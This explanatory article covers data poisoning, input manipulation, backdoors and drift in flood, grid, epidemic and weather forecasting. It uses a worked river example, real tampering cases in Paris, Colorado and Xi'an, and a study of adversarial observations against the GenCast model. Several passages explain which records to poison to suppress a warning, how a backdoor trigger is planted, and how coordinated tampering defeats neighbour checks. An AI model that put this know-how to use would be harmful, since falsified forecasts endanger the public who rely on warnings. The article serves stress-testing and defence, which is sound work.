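# Data poisoning and distribution-drift stress tests for forecasting and simulation models used in public decisions

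## How forecasts and simulations fail, and how they are stress-tested

Governments, grid operators and health agencies rely on two broad types of model. A forecasting model uses statistics or machine learning to predict a future quantity, such as tomorrow's river level or electricity demand, from past and current data. A simulation model uses stated rules or equations to calculate how a system changes step by step, often to compare policies. For example, an epidemic simulation moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered, and a health department can run it with and without school closures. Both types can go wrong because someone has falsified the data or because the world has changed since the modellers collected it. A stress test deliberately runs a model under a specified problem of this kind and checks the result against a criterion for passing.

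### From output to decision

A model's output usually leads to action, such as closing a barrier or sending a warning, when it reaches a threshold that officials chose in advance. *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013), a guide for England's Environment Agency, explains how such thresholds work for rivers and coasts. Flood forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. They use the share of runs in which the water passes a given level as the probability that it will. In one of the guide's examples, the threshold is a 35% chance of water above 5.0 m, so a forecast of 40% leads to a recommendation to act.

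The percentage can come from a simple calculation. Suppose an action costs £10,000 and prevents an average of £50,000 of damage when a flood occurs. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of flooding exceeds 20%, because £10,000 is 20% of £50,000. The duty officer still has discretion, and in a marginal case, such as 21%, may hold back after a run of false alarms for fear that the public will stop listening. The calculation assumes what Dale and Wicks call reliability, which means that events forecast at 60% should happen about 60% of the time. If false or outdated data make the forecasts unreliable, the threshold no longer balances the cost of acting against the expected damage as officials intended.

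Some public forecasts are not meant to predict the most likely outcome, which affects how they should be tested. The Flood Forecasting Centre sends its *Flood Guidance Statement* to the UK and Welsh governments and emergency responders every day, rating each area by the likelihood and impact of flooding combined. The statement describes a reasonable worst case, so real floods are often milder than forecast. A test based on raw error would wrongly count that difference as a fault.

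Electricity operators use forecasts more to schedule generation than to raise alarms. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) writes that if a demand forecast is too low, the grid is short of power in a surge, and if it is too high, operators commit too much generation and disrupt frequency and voltage.

A simulation can also set the threshold that triggers a lockdown. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert system that Austin, Texas, adopted in May 2020. The researchers simulated the epidemic under many possible thresholds and looked for those that kept costly restrictions as short as possible while giving a 95% assurance that intensive-care patients would fit into 331 beds. In the version they computed from October 2020, the city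 would move to its yellow, orange and red stages when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions passed 10, 20 and 120. False admission counts could therefore trigger the wrong stage, and a false assumption in the simulation could put the thresholds in the wrong place. Something like the second error occurred when the estimate of usable intensive-care beds later fell to 200. The city lowered its triggers, and the red stage began on 23 December 2020.

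### A river with three records

A toy example makes the kinds of failure easier to tell apart. An agency has records of three storms, with 10, 20 and 30 mm of rain, after which the river stood at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m. It forecasts the level as b times rainfall, and chooses b by least squares, meaning the value that makes the squared gaps between formula and records as small as possible. For a line through the origin,

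b = sum of (rainfall × level) ÷ sum of (rainfall²) = (5 + 20 + 45) ÷ (100 + 400 + 900) = 70 ÷ 1,400 = 0.05 m per mm.

The agency issues a warning when the forecast reaches 2.8 m, which corresponds to 56 mm of rain. A storm of 60 mm gives a forecast of 3.0 m, and the warning goes out. (No real agency would rely on three records, and 60 mm is twice the largest storm in the archive. That second weakness becomes important below.)

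### Falsified data

Training-data poisoning means falsifying the records used to fit a model so that the fitted model errs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. Suppose someone changes the last river level from 1.5 m to 1.2 m. The upper sum falls from 70 to 61, b falls to about 0.0436, and the forecast for a 60 mm storm falls to 2.61 m. No warning goes out, but the river still rises to 3.0 m. Until someone refits the model on accurate records, every storm between 56 and about 64 mm will cause a flood without a warning.

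The effect on the forecast depends on which record the attacker changes. In this fit each level counts in proportion to its rainfall, so taking 0.3 m off the 30 mm record moves b three times as far as taking 0.3 m off the 10 mm record. That change to the 10 mm record would leave the forecast at 2.87 m, and the warning would still go out. Taking about 0.16 m off the 30 mm record would have been enough to prevent the warning.

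The agency might notice the change to 1.2 m, because the three points no longer lie on a line and the new formula misses the middle record by 13 cm, which would look odd in such a clean archive. But if an attacker lowered all three levels by 10%, they would become 0.45, 0.9 and 1.35 m, which lie exactly on a line with b = 0.045. The forecast for 60 mm would be 2.7 m, again below the threshold, and checking the formula against its own records would show no error. The agency would need data from outside the archive, such as readings from a second river gauge. NIST draws a related distinction for machine learning in general between poisoning that degrades a model overall, which ordinary performance metrics usually reveal, and poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases, which is much harder to defend against.

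Input manipulation falsifies the current data fed into an already fitted model, without altering the archive. Here b is still 0.05, but the rain gauge reads 55 mm instead of 60, so the forecast is 2.75 m and again there is no warning. Understating the rainfall by 5 mm prevents the warning only because the true rainfall is 4 mm above the warning threshold. In a 100 mm storm, the same understatement would not prevent the warning. The false reading also affects only one forecast, unless it enters the archive, in which case it becomes training-data poisoning at the next refit.

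A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and that has no effect until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The river formula is too simple to hold one, because its single coefficient cannot treat one pattern differently from the rest. A more flexible model that also used a second rain gauge could hold one. The attacker would add to the archive several heavy storms in which the second gauge read exactly 7.7 mm and the river stayed low. The fitted model would then forecast normally on other days but far too low whenever that gauge read 7.7 mm, and the attacker would make it do so on the day of the flood. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the live data, which makes them hard to carry out. They are also hard to detect, because an ordinary accuracy test would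 include the trigger only by chance.

The motive for such falsification can be as ordinary as insurance money. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a 2024 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, describes two men who covered rain gauges, filled them with silicone and cut their wires in 2016 and 2017. They wanted the gauges to record less rain because federal crop insurance pays out when rainfall is low. Some of the gauges belonged to the US weather and ocean agency. The men agreed to pay over $6.5 million and received prison terms of two and six months. In the river example, the same fault, a gauge that reads too low, suppresses the warning.

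Hershkovitz lists more possible attackers, including states and their proxies, insiders with a grievance, business rivals, criminals and activists. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armed forces come to depend on AI to support their decisions, their opponents will corrupt the data behind it, with economic loss and harm to civilians as possible side effects. These are arguments about who stands to gain, whereas the Colorado case is narrower but documented.

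### Drift

Distribution drift is a change in the data, or in the relation the model describes, that makes past data unrepresentative of the present. It can occur without an attacker. When developers pave the fields upstream, less rain soaks into the ground, and the true b rises to 0.06. A storm of 50 mm now brings the river to 3.0 m, but the model, still using 0.05, predicts 2.5 m. The agency could not distinguish this from poisoning by its forecast errors alone, because the fitted b is too low in both cases. Hershkovitz makes the same point about power grids, where the errors of a poisoned forecast resemble ordinary drift, which delays detection.

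Two sorts of change go by the name of drift, and a little notation separates them. Write X for the inputs (rainfall) and y for the outcome (river level). The joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

P(X, y) = P(y|X) × P(X).

P(X) describes how often each amount of rain occurs, and P(y|X) describes which river levels follow a given amount. Paving changes P(y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome. If the climate brings more 60 mm storms but each millimetre of rain still raises the river by 5 cm, only the inputs, P(X), have drifted.

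Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" when the inputs change but the relation does not. The plain descriptions "drift in the inputs" and "drift in the relation" are safer.

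Drift in the inputs does harm only if the model is wrong for some inputs. The agency fitted its line to storms of 10 to 30 mm. If the real river overflows its banks at 60 mm and spreads across the fields, the line has always been wrong for storms that size, and a wetter climate exposes the error more often. The agency can detect drift in the inputs from its rainfall records before any flood, but it can detect drift in the relation between rainfall and river level only by comparing forecasts with measured river levels, which may be after a forecast has already failed.

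The speed of drift also matters. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial drifting data, distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from incremental drift, which changes conditions slightly at every step, as paving one field after another would. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions alternate for a while before the new one takes over, and in recurrent drift, an old condition returns. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts drift to changes that nobody could foresee, so seasonal changes such as hotter summers and cooler winters do not count. That definition is reasonable, but foreseeable changes can still cause errors. The river agency's formula has no term for the season and would go wrong on frozen ground every winter.

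Simulations have the same problem when people stop behaving as the rules assume. The Austin system grew out of a pilot study, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, whose model switched between a relaxed state and a lockdown. The modellers estimated that the city's first stay-home order had cut transmission by about 95%. They expected adherence to decline, so they built a guess about that drift into the model by assuming that later lockdowns would cut transmission by only 90%.

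The usual remedy for drift is to refit often on recent data, but this can also let in poisoned data. In one example from NIST, operators of industrial plants retrain their attack detectors on fresh data to keep up with changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach such a detector to ignore a later attack. The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists also involved systems that kept updating on data outsiders could supply: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. An agency that refits every week picks up real changes, such as the paved fields, sooner, but it also picks up false records sooner.

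### The parts of a stress test

The testers of the river model first have to state the condition they will impose, for example "one record in the archive is wrong by 0.3 m" or "the true b has risen by a fifth". If the condition involves an attacker, they also need a threat model, which states what they assume the attacker wants, knows and can change. These assumptions can decide the result. NIST uses "white-box" for attacks that assume full knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker on the river would alter the 30 mm record and suppress the warning, while an attacker who knew nothing of the formula might alter the 10 mm record by the same amount and fail. A report that the model "withstood poisoning" therefore means little without the threat model. For drift, testers instead need a drift scenario, which states what changes, how far and how fast.

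A stress test can measure forecast error, which is the gap between forecast and outcome, or decision loss, which is the harm or cost of the decision that the forecast leads to. A small forecast error can come with a large decision loss, and vice versa. The table uses the costs from Dale and Wicks's example, in which a missed warning results in £50,000 of preventable damage but saves the £10,000 that acting would have cost.

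| Case | River reaches | Forecast | Forecast error | Warning | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, 60 mm | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 0 | Yes | None |
| Input manipulation, 60 mm | 3.0 m | 2.75 m | 0.25 m | No | £40,000 |
| Poisoned record, 60 mm | 3.0 m | 2.61 m | 0.39 m | No | £40,000 |
| Paving, 50 mm | 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | No | £40,000 |
| Poisoned record, 80 mm | 4.0 m | 3.49 m | 0.51 m | Yes | None |

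The largest error in the table does no harm because the forecast stays above the threshold, while the smallest error does as much harm as any other. A study that reports only how far an attack moved the forecast therefore doesn't show whether the attack would have changed anyone's decision.

The pass criterion sets how much error or loss the testers will accept. Suppose the agency requires a warning for every flood above 2.8 m, even if b has risen to 0.06. The present model fails because storms between about 47 and 56 mm would cause floods without a warning. The agency could pass the test by issuing warnings at a forecast of 2.33 m instead of 2.8 m. But if the paving never happens, it will issue a false warning for every storm in that range.

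This is why a criterion also needs a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which the alarm goes off. Without one, a model that issued a warning every day would pass. At the costs above, four false alarms cancel the gain from one correct warning.

The same holds for a check that looks for tampering. If it wrongly flags 1% of untampered daily readings at a gauge where someone tampers once in ten years, staff will investigate about 36 false flags in that time for the one real case, and they will probably investigate the later flags less carefully.

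### Backtests

A backtest runs a model on past events, using only the information its users had at each date. To backtest the river model for a flood in March, the tester fits b on records up to February, enters the rainfall data available on the morning of the forecast, and compares the forecast with what the river did.

Tests for drift need to keep records in time order. In machine learning, it is common to shuffle all the records and set some aside at random for testing. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) reports the argument that random splits can hide drift. In the river example, suppose the three old storms are followed, after the paving, by three new ones of the same sizes, with levels of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 m. A model fitted equally on both periods has b = 0.055 and misses a new 30 mm storm by 0.15 m. A model fitted only on the old storms, the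 only data available when the forecast would have been made, misses it by 0.30 m. Shuffling halves the apparent error because it includes later storms in the fit.

Corrected archives cause a subtler mistake. If the agency discovers a week after the flood that its gauge had read 55 mm, it may amend the entry to 60. A tester who later replays the event from the amended archive will get a forecast of 3.0 m and a warning, and may conclude that the system worked, even though nobody received a warning at the time.

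Even a careful backtest covers only past events. Testers have to construct the conditions themselves to test a model against a storm larger than any on record or an attack that no one has yet tried.

### Three kinds of evidence

The value of stress tests depends on what they have caught, and the evidence for that is of three kinds, from strongest to weakest. Prospective evidence means that a test flagged a failure before it did harm. For example, a clerk compares two gauges in the morning, finds 5 mm missing, and the warning goes out. Retrospective evidence means that a test, run afterwards on the data available at the time, would have flagged a real failure. Experimental evidence means that a test has succeeded only on faults that the experimenters introduced.

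Retrospective evidence comes from real failures, but it is vulnerable to hindsight. Someone reviewing a known failure, such as the influenza estimates of Google Flu Trends, already knows what to look for and can adjust the alarm until it goes off on the right date. Reporting the false-alarm rate over all the other dates is a fair guard against this, and a retrospective claim without that rate deserves some suspicion.

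Experiments can show that a failure is possible and that a given test can find it, but not how often the failure occurs outside the laboratory or whether real attackers would choose that method. NIST lists several cases in which researchers got past commercial malware and email filters, but notes that these demonstrations led to no attacks in the wild. It also reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, not the mathematical optimisation that researchers favour. Although phishing detection differs from flood forecasting, this finding gives a reason to doubt that a defence against optimised attacks also protects against the likely ones. There is even less evidence about poisoning outside the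 laboratory. NIST considers such attacks difficult to mount in the real world, and none of the three incidents it describes involved a forecasting model.

Simulation studies need particular care because researchers may use the same model to generate a problem and to evaluate the response to it. Yang and colleagues ran 300 simulated epidemics under each of several alert systems. Demand for intensive care exceeded Austin's capacity in 2.7% of the simulations that used their own thresholds, compared with 38% of those that used thresholds adapted from France's. This result is a good reason to prefer their thresholds if the virus and the public behave as the simulation assumes, but it is tentative evidence at best about an epidemic in which they don't.

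Prospective evidence is the most convincing and probably the least well recorded. When a check works, the warning goes out or staff repair the gauge, and there is no disaster to investigate. A shortage of published successes therefore doesn't support stress tests, but it is weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

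## Tampering with weather and air-quality instruments

The simplest way to falsify a model's data is to interfere with the instrument. Many weather stations are unguarded, and a person can warm a thermometer or cover a rain gauge without understanding the model. Courts in the United States and China have convicted people for such schemes. A case in France from April 2026 is only suspected, but the readings are public.

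### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle airport

Météo-France, the national weather service, runs an automatic station at Paris's largest airport. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the station's daily maximum to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. On the evening of 6 April, the reading rose about 4 °C in 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C, and then fell back, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. The temperature jumped again nine days later. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports station data showing that it fell from 18.8 °C in the late afternoon to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly.

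Traders made money from both spikes. Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo* reports that just before six in the evening on 6 April, the odds on Polymarket implied a 95% chance that 18 °C would remain the day's maximum. An account opened two days earlier then won about $14,000. On 15 April, a trader who had bet that 18 °C would not be the maximum made more than $21,000, roughly 180 times the stake. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

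People outside Météo-France reported the suspicious readings. Members of Infoclimat, a French non-profit association of climate enthusiasts, noticed the first spike that evening, when Météo-France was showing 22 °C for Paris after an afternoon that had averaged about 18 °C. According to Newsit's *Γαλλία*, they alerted the agency again after the second spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, also reported the readings. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport gendarmes for interference with an automated data-processing system, citing physical findings on one of its instruments, but declined to give details.

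Investigators have not publicly confirmed a cause, but meteorologists suspect that someone held a heating device near the sensor. Police had arrested nobody by late April, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), and no charge appears to have been reported since. The French authorities ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but on the grounds of illegal betting (Lellouche, *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*, 2026).

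### Checking the Paris readings

A comparison with neighbouring stations gives the clearest result. A simple version takes the reading under test and subtracts the median, or middle value, of the readings nearby. (The median is safer than the average because one faulty neighbour hardly moves it.) On 6 April the surrounding stations stayed near 18 °C, according to Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d'un scandale crypto*. At the peak the difference was therefore

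22.5 − 18 = 4.5 °C,

against about 0.5 °C before the rise began. Suppose the agency flags any difference above 3 °C. The check would have flagged the reading, and would have done so even if the neighbours had really been at 19 °C.

The press gave no temperatures from neighbouring stations for 15 April, but Ta Nea reports that no nearby station recorded a matching change on either date. The check can therefore compare temperature changes instead of levels. The reading at Charles de Gaulle rose by 5.0 °C in 12 minutes, so if readings at neighbouring stations rose by at most 1 °C, the gap widened by at least 4 °C.

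This evidence is retrospective and lacks a false-alarm rate. With a reading every minute, even a rate of 0.1% would mean one or two false flags a day at this station. Raising the limit would reduce false flags, but it would also let a careful tamperer make larger changes undetected. A change of 1 °C can decide a bet on whole degrees, and that is well within the ordinary difference between two airfields. Whoever caused the Paris spikes probably made them larger than necessary, and so easier to detect.

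A check on the rate of change needs only the station's own record. On 15 April the reading rose 5.0 °C in 12 minutes, an average of about 0.42 °C a minute. If the rise was steady, a rule that flags jumps of more than 1 °C from one minute to the next would have missed it, but a rule that flags rises of more than 3 °C in ten minutes would have caught it, since the reading rose about 4.2 °C in that time. Real weather can also change this fast, for instance when a thunderstorm sends out a burst of cold air, so a flag is a reason to check the reading rather than delete it.

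The humidity drop is harder to interpret than the press coverage suggests. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold at that temperature:

relative humidity = vapour pressure ÷ saturation vapour pressure.

The saturation pressure of water vapour is about 19.2 hPa at 16.9 °C and 26.2 hPa at 21.9 °C, so heating the air from the lower temperature to the higher without adding moisture cuts relative humidity to 19.2 ÷ 26.2, or 73%, of its earlier value. A relative humidity of 70%, for example, would fall to about 51%. Either a heating device or a natural gust of warm, dry air would produce this drop. The drop makes an electronic fault in the thermometer less likely, provided that a separate sensor measured the humidity. A gust should have come with a change of wind and reached other stations, but Paul Marquis, a meteorologist quoted by Clubic, pointed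 out that there was no sign of either on 6 April.

Physical inspection is slower, but it can produce evidence prosecutors can use and show how easy the tampering would have been. Reporters found a metre-high fence beside a public road, no camera covering the station, and a small padlock added to the instrument shelter after the suspicions arose.

Météo-France has not said publicly whether any automatic check flagged the readings. If one did, the 22 °C reading still appeared in the Paris figure that Infoclimat's members saw on the evening of 6 April, and the flag did not lead anyone to secure the station before 15 April.

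Polymarket had no neighbour check because it settled each bet on one station. On 19 April it switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, without announcing the change, and it did not reverse the payouts. Critics objected that the new arrangement still used a single source, and they seem right. Had Polymarket used the median of three stations on 6 April, with readings of 22.5, 18 and 18 °C, the result would have been 18 °C, and a cheat would have had to heat two thermometers at once to raise it. On 14 August, Kalshi, a rival platform, changed the source for its New York temperature bets from the US National Weather Service to a private firm, The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports the change without linking it to tampering.

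Gamblers were already offering US weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures in the 1920s, the historian Jamie Pietruska writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In St. Louis, some altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers, and the Weather Bureau responded by asking editors to refuse any report with erasures on it. Modern data feeds need similar protection between the station and the user, as well as neighbour checks to test whether a reading is plausible.

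### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

Rainfall is harder to check than temperature because zero is a normal reading. The gauges in the American fraud case each contained a small bucket that tipped and sent a signal each time it collected a hundredth of an inch of rain. A covered or plugged gauge sends no signal, just as it would on a dry day.

The two farmers' policies paid out on measured rainfall alone, regardless of the condition of the grass. The Colorado Sun (2024) explains that the programme divides the land into squares of 17 by 17 miles, each with at least four weather stations. A farmer chooses a two-month period and a level, such as 80% of the long-term average, below which the policy pays. If the index were a plain average of four gauges, making one read zero during normal rainfall would lower the index to 75% and trigger a payment. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* reports that the conspirators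 damaged at least 16 stations across both states.

Tampering on that scale weakens the neighbour check. *United States of America v. Mark Desmond Fox* (2023), an indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, charged a farmhand who worked for Patrick Esch, one of the farmers. It alleges that the gauge at Syracuse, Kansas, was plugged on 28 March 2017 and the gauge at Coolidge, about 15 miles away, the following day. With both plugged, the gauges would have agreed in the next storm, so comparing them would not have revealed the tampering.

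The conspirators could not tamper with the radar, which showed forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Pueblo, Colorado, that storms were passing over stations that reported no rain. Technicians kept finding damage, starting with cut wires at Syracuse on New Year's Day 2017, and had filed more than a dozen repair tickets by the end of April. Jennifer Stark, who ran the office, told the Sun that it had not occurred to her or her staff that people were tampering with the stations. Early in 2017, investigators at the US Department of Agriculture who had noticed unusually high insurance payouts in the same area contacted the office, and the payouts were linked to the station problems.

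According to the indictment, Esch deposited six insurance cheques worth a total of $2.95 million on 23 and 28 June 2017, months after the first repair tickets. The technicians had found the physical evidence in time, but nobody used it to put the claims on hold. Recovery took until 2024, when the farmers agreed to pay $3.5 million in civil settlements and $3.1 million in criminal restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado.

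The farmhand later became an official whistleblower and told investigators that the fraud dated back to at least 2010. If so, every check missed it for six years or more. The farmhand was also extorting money from Esch at the time, and a prosecutor told AgWeb that he mixed truth with falsehoods. The government looked into earlier years, but time limits restricted prosecution, so the claim remains untested.

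### Air samplers in Xi'an

In the Chinese case, the people responsible for the instrument tampered with it. The monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an was one of 13 state-controlled stations in the city. It sent hourly readings to the national monitoring centre, which published them live and used them in national air-quality bulletins, according to the summary of the case on InforMEA, a database of environmental law. When the station moved to a university rooftop in February 2016, its manager kept a key and a record of the computer passwords, Sixth Tone reports.

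Court papers described in Caixin Global's *Court papers reveal how officials faked Xi'an air pollution readings* (2018) record 28 acts of tampering with air monitors in Xi'an in February and early March 2016. A manager and his subordinates stuffed cotton into the samplers, and the cotton filtered out particles before the instrument could count them. The manager testified that the director of a district environmental protection bureau had ordered him to do whatever it took to lower the readings. The director told the court that performance reviews had put him under immense pressure. Caixin Global's *Seven imprisoned for stuffing cotton into air pollution monitors to skew readings* (2017) reports that in June 2017 the court imprisoned seven people for more than a year each, including two former heads of district bureaus.

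The cotton lowered the readings so much that the national centre noticed and sent inspectors. They found that someone had deleted the station's surveillance video for March, according to IFLScience's *Chinese environmental officials arrested for faking air pollution results*, a secondary account based on Chinese press reports. Password rules and locked doors did not protect the station because the culprits had the keys. Only an organisation outside the district, with no stake in its performance reviews, acted on the data.

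Officials in another Chinese city, Linfen, interfered with all six of the city's monitoring stations nearly 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. A court convicted 16 people, according to Shine's *Shanxi city clears the air over pollution*. If all six stations read 30% too low, comparing each one with the median of the others would not reveal the error. A check would have to compare the city's readings with those from other cities or with a separate kind of measurement, as radar provided in Colorado.

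### Who noticed, and what it cost

There is no public evidence that an automatic check on the instrument stopped a false reading in any of these cases. In Paris, hobbyists, traders and a meteorologist with a commercial interest in the station questioned the readings. In Colorado, forecasters noticed that the readings did not match the radar. China's national centre may have used software to spot the low readings at Xi'an, but the published accounts do not confirm this. The most systematic check on record, the Department of Agriculture's data analysis, looked for anomalies in insurance payouts as well as in rainfall. Unusual bets were a similar clue in Paris. When the motive is fraud, checking financial transactions may detect tampering better than checking temperatures, but it would not help against a tamperer who wants to cause a bad forecast and places no bet.

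Strictly speaking, all of this evidence is retrospective, because the false readings had already entered public records, and in Paris and Colorado the money had also been paid out. We also can't use these cases to estimate what share of tampering such checks catch, because they don't include undetected tampering.

The known damage from the three incidents is to records and payouts, and no public account identifies a forecast that changed as a result. The tampering still created a risk, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the readings from Charles de Gaulle. In 9NEWS's *How a farmer's crime with pie pans led to a federal felony*, a National Weather Service official said that forecasters use live rainfall data to warn of flash floods, though radar would still have shown a storm over a plugged gauge.

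Experts differ on the lasting harm to the archive. Stark told AgWeb that the conspirators had permanently changed the country's climate record. Colorado's state climatologist, Russ Schumacher, said the gaps have no significant effect on the official record as a whole, but the affected stations no longer have a long, consistent series. Schumacher's view is probably the better guide for a model fitted on many stations, and Stark's for a model fitted on a single gauge, like the river formula above. A large weather model is also less exposed to one bad thermometer, because data assimilation, which merges observations with a short-range forecast, can reject or give less weight to a reading far from the value expected from the forecast and neighbouring stations. Small coordinated changes at many stations would be harder to screen out.

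## Small false observations in the GenCast weather model

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested GenCast, an AI weather model that Google released in 2024, by adding tiny, coordinated errors to the global weather data it starts from. GenCast then forecast storms and heat where its original forecasts had none, and in another trial it missed the rain from a real cyclone. The researchers did not touch the model's training, so this is input manipulation, not poisoning. The experiment shows that the model is fragile, but it is much less certain that anyone could exploit this in a working weather service. The researchers altered the finished map of current weather, whereas a real attacker would have to go through the instruments.

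### From two weather states to a forecast

GenCast represents the atmosphere as a grid, which has 65,160 points at the one-degree spacing used in the experiments. Each point has values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables, many of them at several heights. Together, these more than five million values are called a weather state. The model takes the two latest states, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours ahead. It then treats this prediction as the latest state and repeats the step, so four steps make a two-day forecast.

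GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts each step from random noise and gradually removes the noise in about 40 passes, guided by the two known states. Different noise leads to a slightly different forecast, so repeated runs give an ensemble. Unlike physics-based models, GenCast contains no equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Google trained it on ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a consistent hourly reconstruction of past global weather. ERA5 is produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to its member states.

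Imgrund and colleagues chose GenCast because it was then the leading AI system. Google has since developed newer models, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) treats its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, as the previous state of the art. The attack might work on these models too, but the experiment did not include them.

### How observations become a weather state

Instruments rarely sit at grid points, and they all make errors. ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its physics-based system after quality control, according to its *From space to forecast* (2026). Data assimilation merges these observations with a short-range forecast made from earlier ones. Meteorologists call the forecast's error the background error and the observations' error the observation error.

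For a single temperature, the merged estimate is the value x that makes this sum as small as possible:

(x − b)² ÷ σb² + (x − y)² ÷ σo²

Here b is the short-range forecast, y is the reading, and σb and σo are the standard deviations, or typical sizes, of their errors. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The forecast gets a weight of 1 and the reading a weight of ¼, so the estimate is

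(10 + ¼ × 12) ÷ 1.25 = 10.4 °C.

If someone had warmed the thermometer by 1 °C, the estimate would have risen by 0.2 °C. With nine other untampered thermometers of the same quality nearby, it would have risen by only about 0.07 °C.

ECMWF uses a method called 4D-Var to solve a far larger version of this problem for the whole atmosphere. The result, called the analysis, is the weather state from which the next forecast starts. It has to be physically consistent as well as close to the readings, so one reading can change the estimates of several variables.

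### The attacker's aims, knowledge and reach

The attacker in the experiment wants a false forecast for a chosen region. In the threat model, the attacker has complete knowledge of GenCast, including its internal parameters. This assumption is strong but fair, because the developers of most leading AI weather models have published their models' parameters. The attacker can also make slight changes to the two weather states that GenCast starts from.

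Imgrund and colleagues suppose that these changes come from a single polar-orbiting satellite. Satellites supply around 90% of the data that weather centres assimilate, and a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every point on Earth about twice a day. Many countries operate such satellites, so the attacker might be an insider, someone who has broken into a ground station, or the operating state itself. The researchers think a government could carry out the attack but ordinary criminals could not.

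The attack is a search for the best changes within a limit:

minimise A( f(Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, Xₜ + δₜ) ), with mean(δ) = 0 and standard deviation(δ) ≤ ε for each variable.

X is the two true states, δ is the changes and f is the forecasting model. A is a score that falls as the forecast gets closer to what the attacker wants. To fake a gale over London, for example, the attacker could use the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast around the city. The zero mean prevents the attacker from simply warming the whole planet, and ε limits the size of the changes.

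GenCast's randomness makes effective false observations hard to find, because one that works with one draw of noise can fail with the next. The researchers therefore built an approximation of the forecasting process that covers both high and low noise levels. When they replaced it with a simpler approximation, the attack lost about two fifths of its effect on wind and two thirds of its effect on rain.

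The researchers set ε, the limit on the added noise, at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so they attribute roughly 1% of the observation error to an average satellite and allow a quarter of that percentage. They use the background error to keep the limit conservative, since they assume it is usually smaller than the observation error.

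The wording of the cap can be read in two ways. It may mean that the changes have a standard deviation of 0.25% of the background error, which is about 0.0025 °C for a temperature with a background error of 1 °C. Or it may mean that the changes can raise the total noise by 0.25%, which would allow changes of about 0.07 °C for the same temperature, because independent errors combine through their squares (1² + 0.07² ≈ 1.0025²). Either way, the changes are far smaller than the spikes at the Paris airport.

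The attacker can spread noise over every value in both states. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the method that percentage refers to the amount of noise rather than the share of measurements altered.

### Storms and heat that were not there

The researchers drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and paired each with a random time in 2022. To produce a false extreme in wind, temperature or rain, they altered the true states from ERA5 two days before the target time and used the median of five GenCast forecasts. The table gives average results from the published conference version. The last column shows how often an idealised statistical test would detect an attack just strong enough to produce an extreme.

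| Variable | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average shift at the 0.25% cap | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

These shifts are very large. The wind figure equals 111 km/h averaged over 12 hours, a little below the 119 km/h at which a Category 1 hurricane begins. Two earlier attacks, designed for image generators and robots, were much less effective. Neither produced a false extreme in wind or rain within the cap, and only one did so for temperature. The newer attack needed somewhat more noise at sites farther from the equator, but the average stayed below the cap everywhere.

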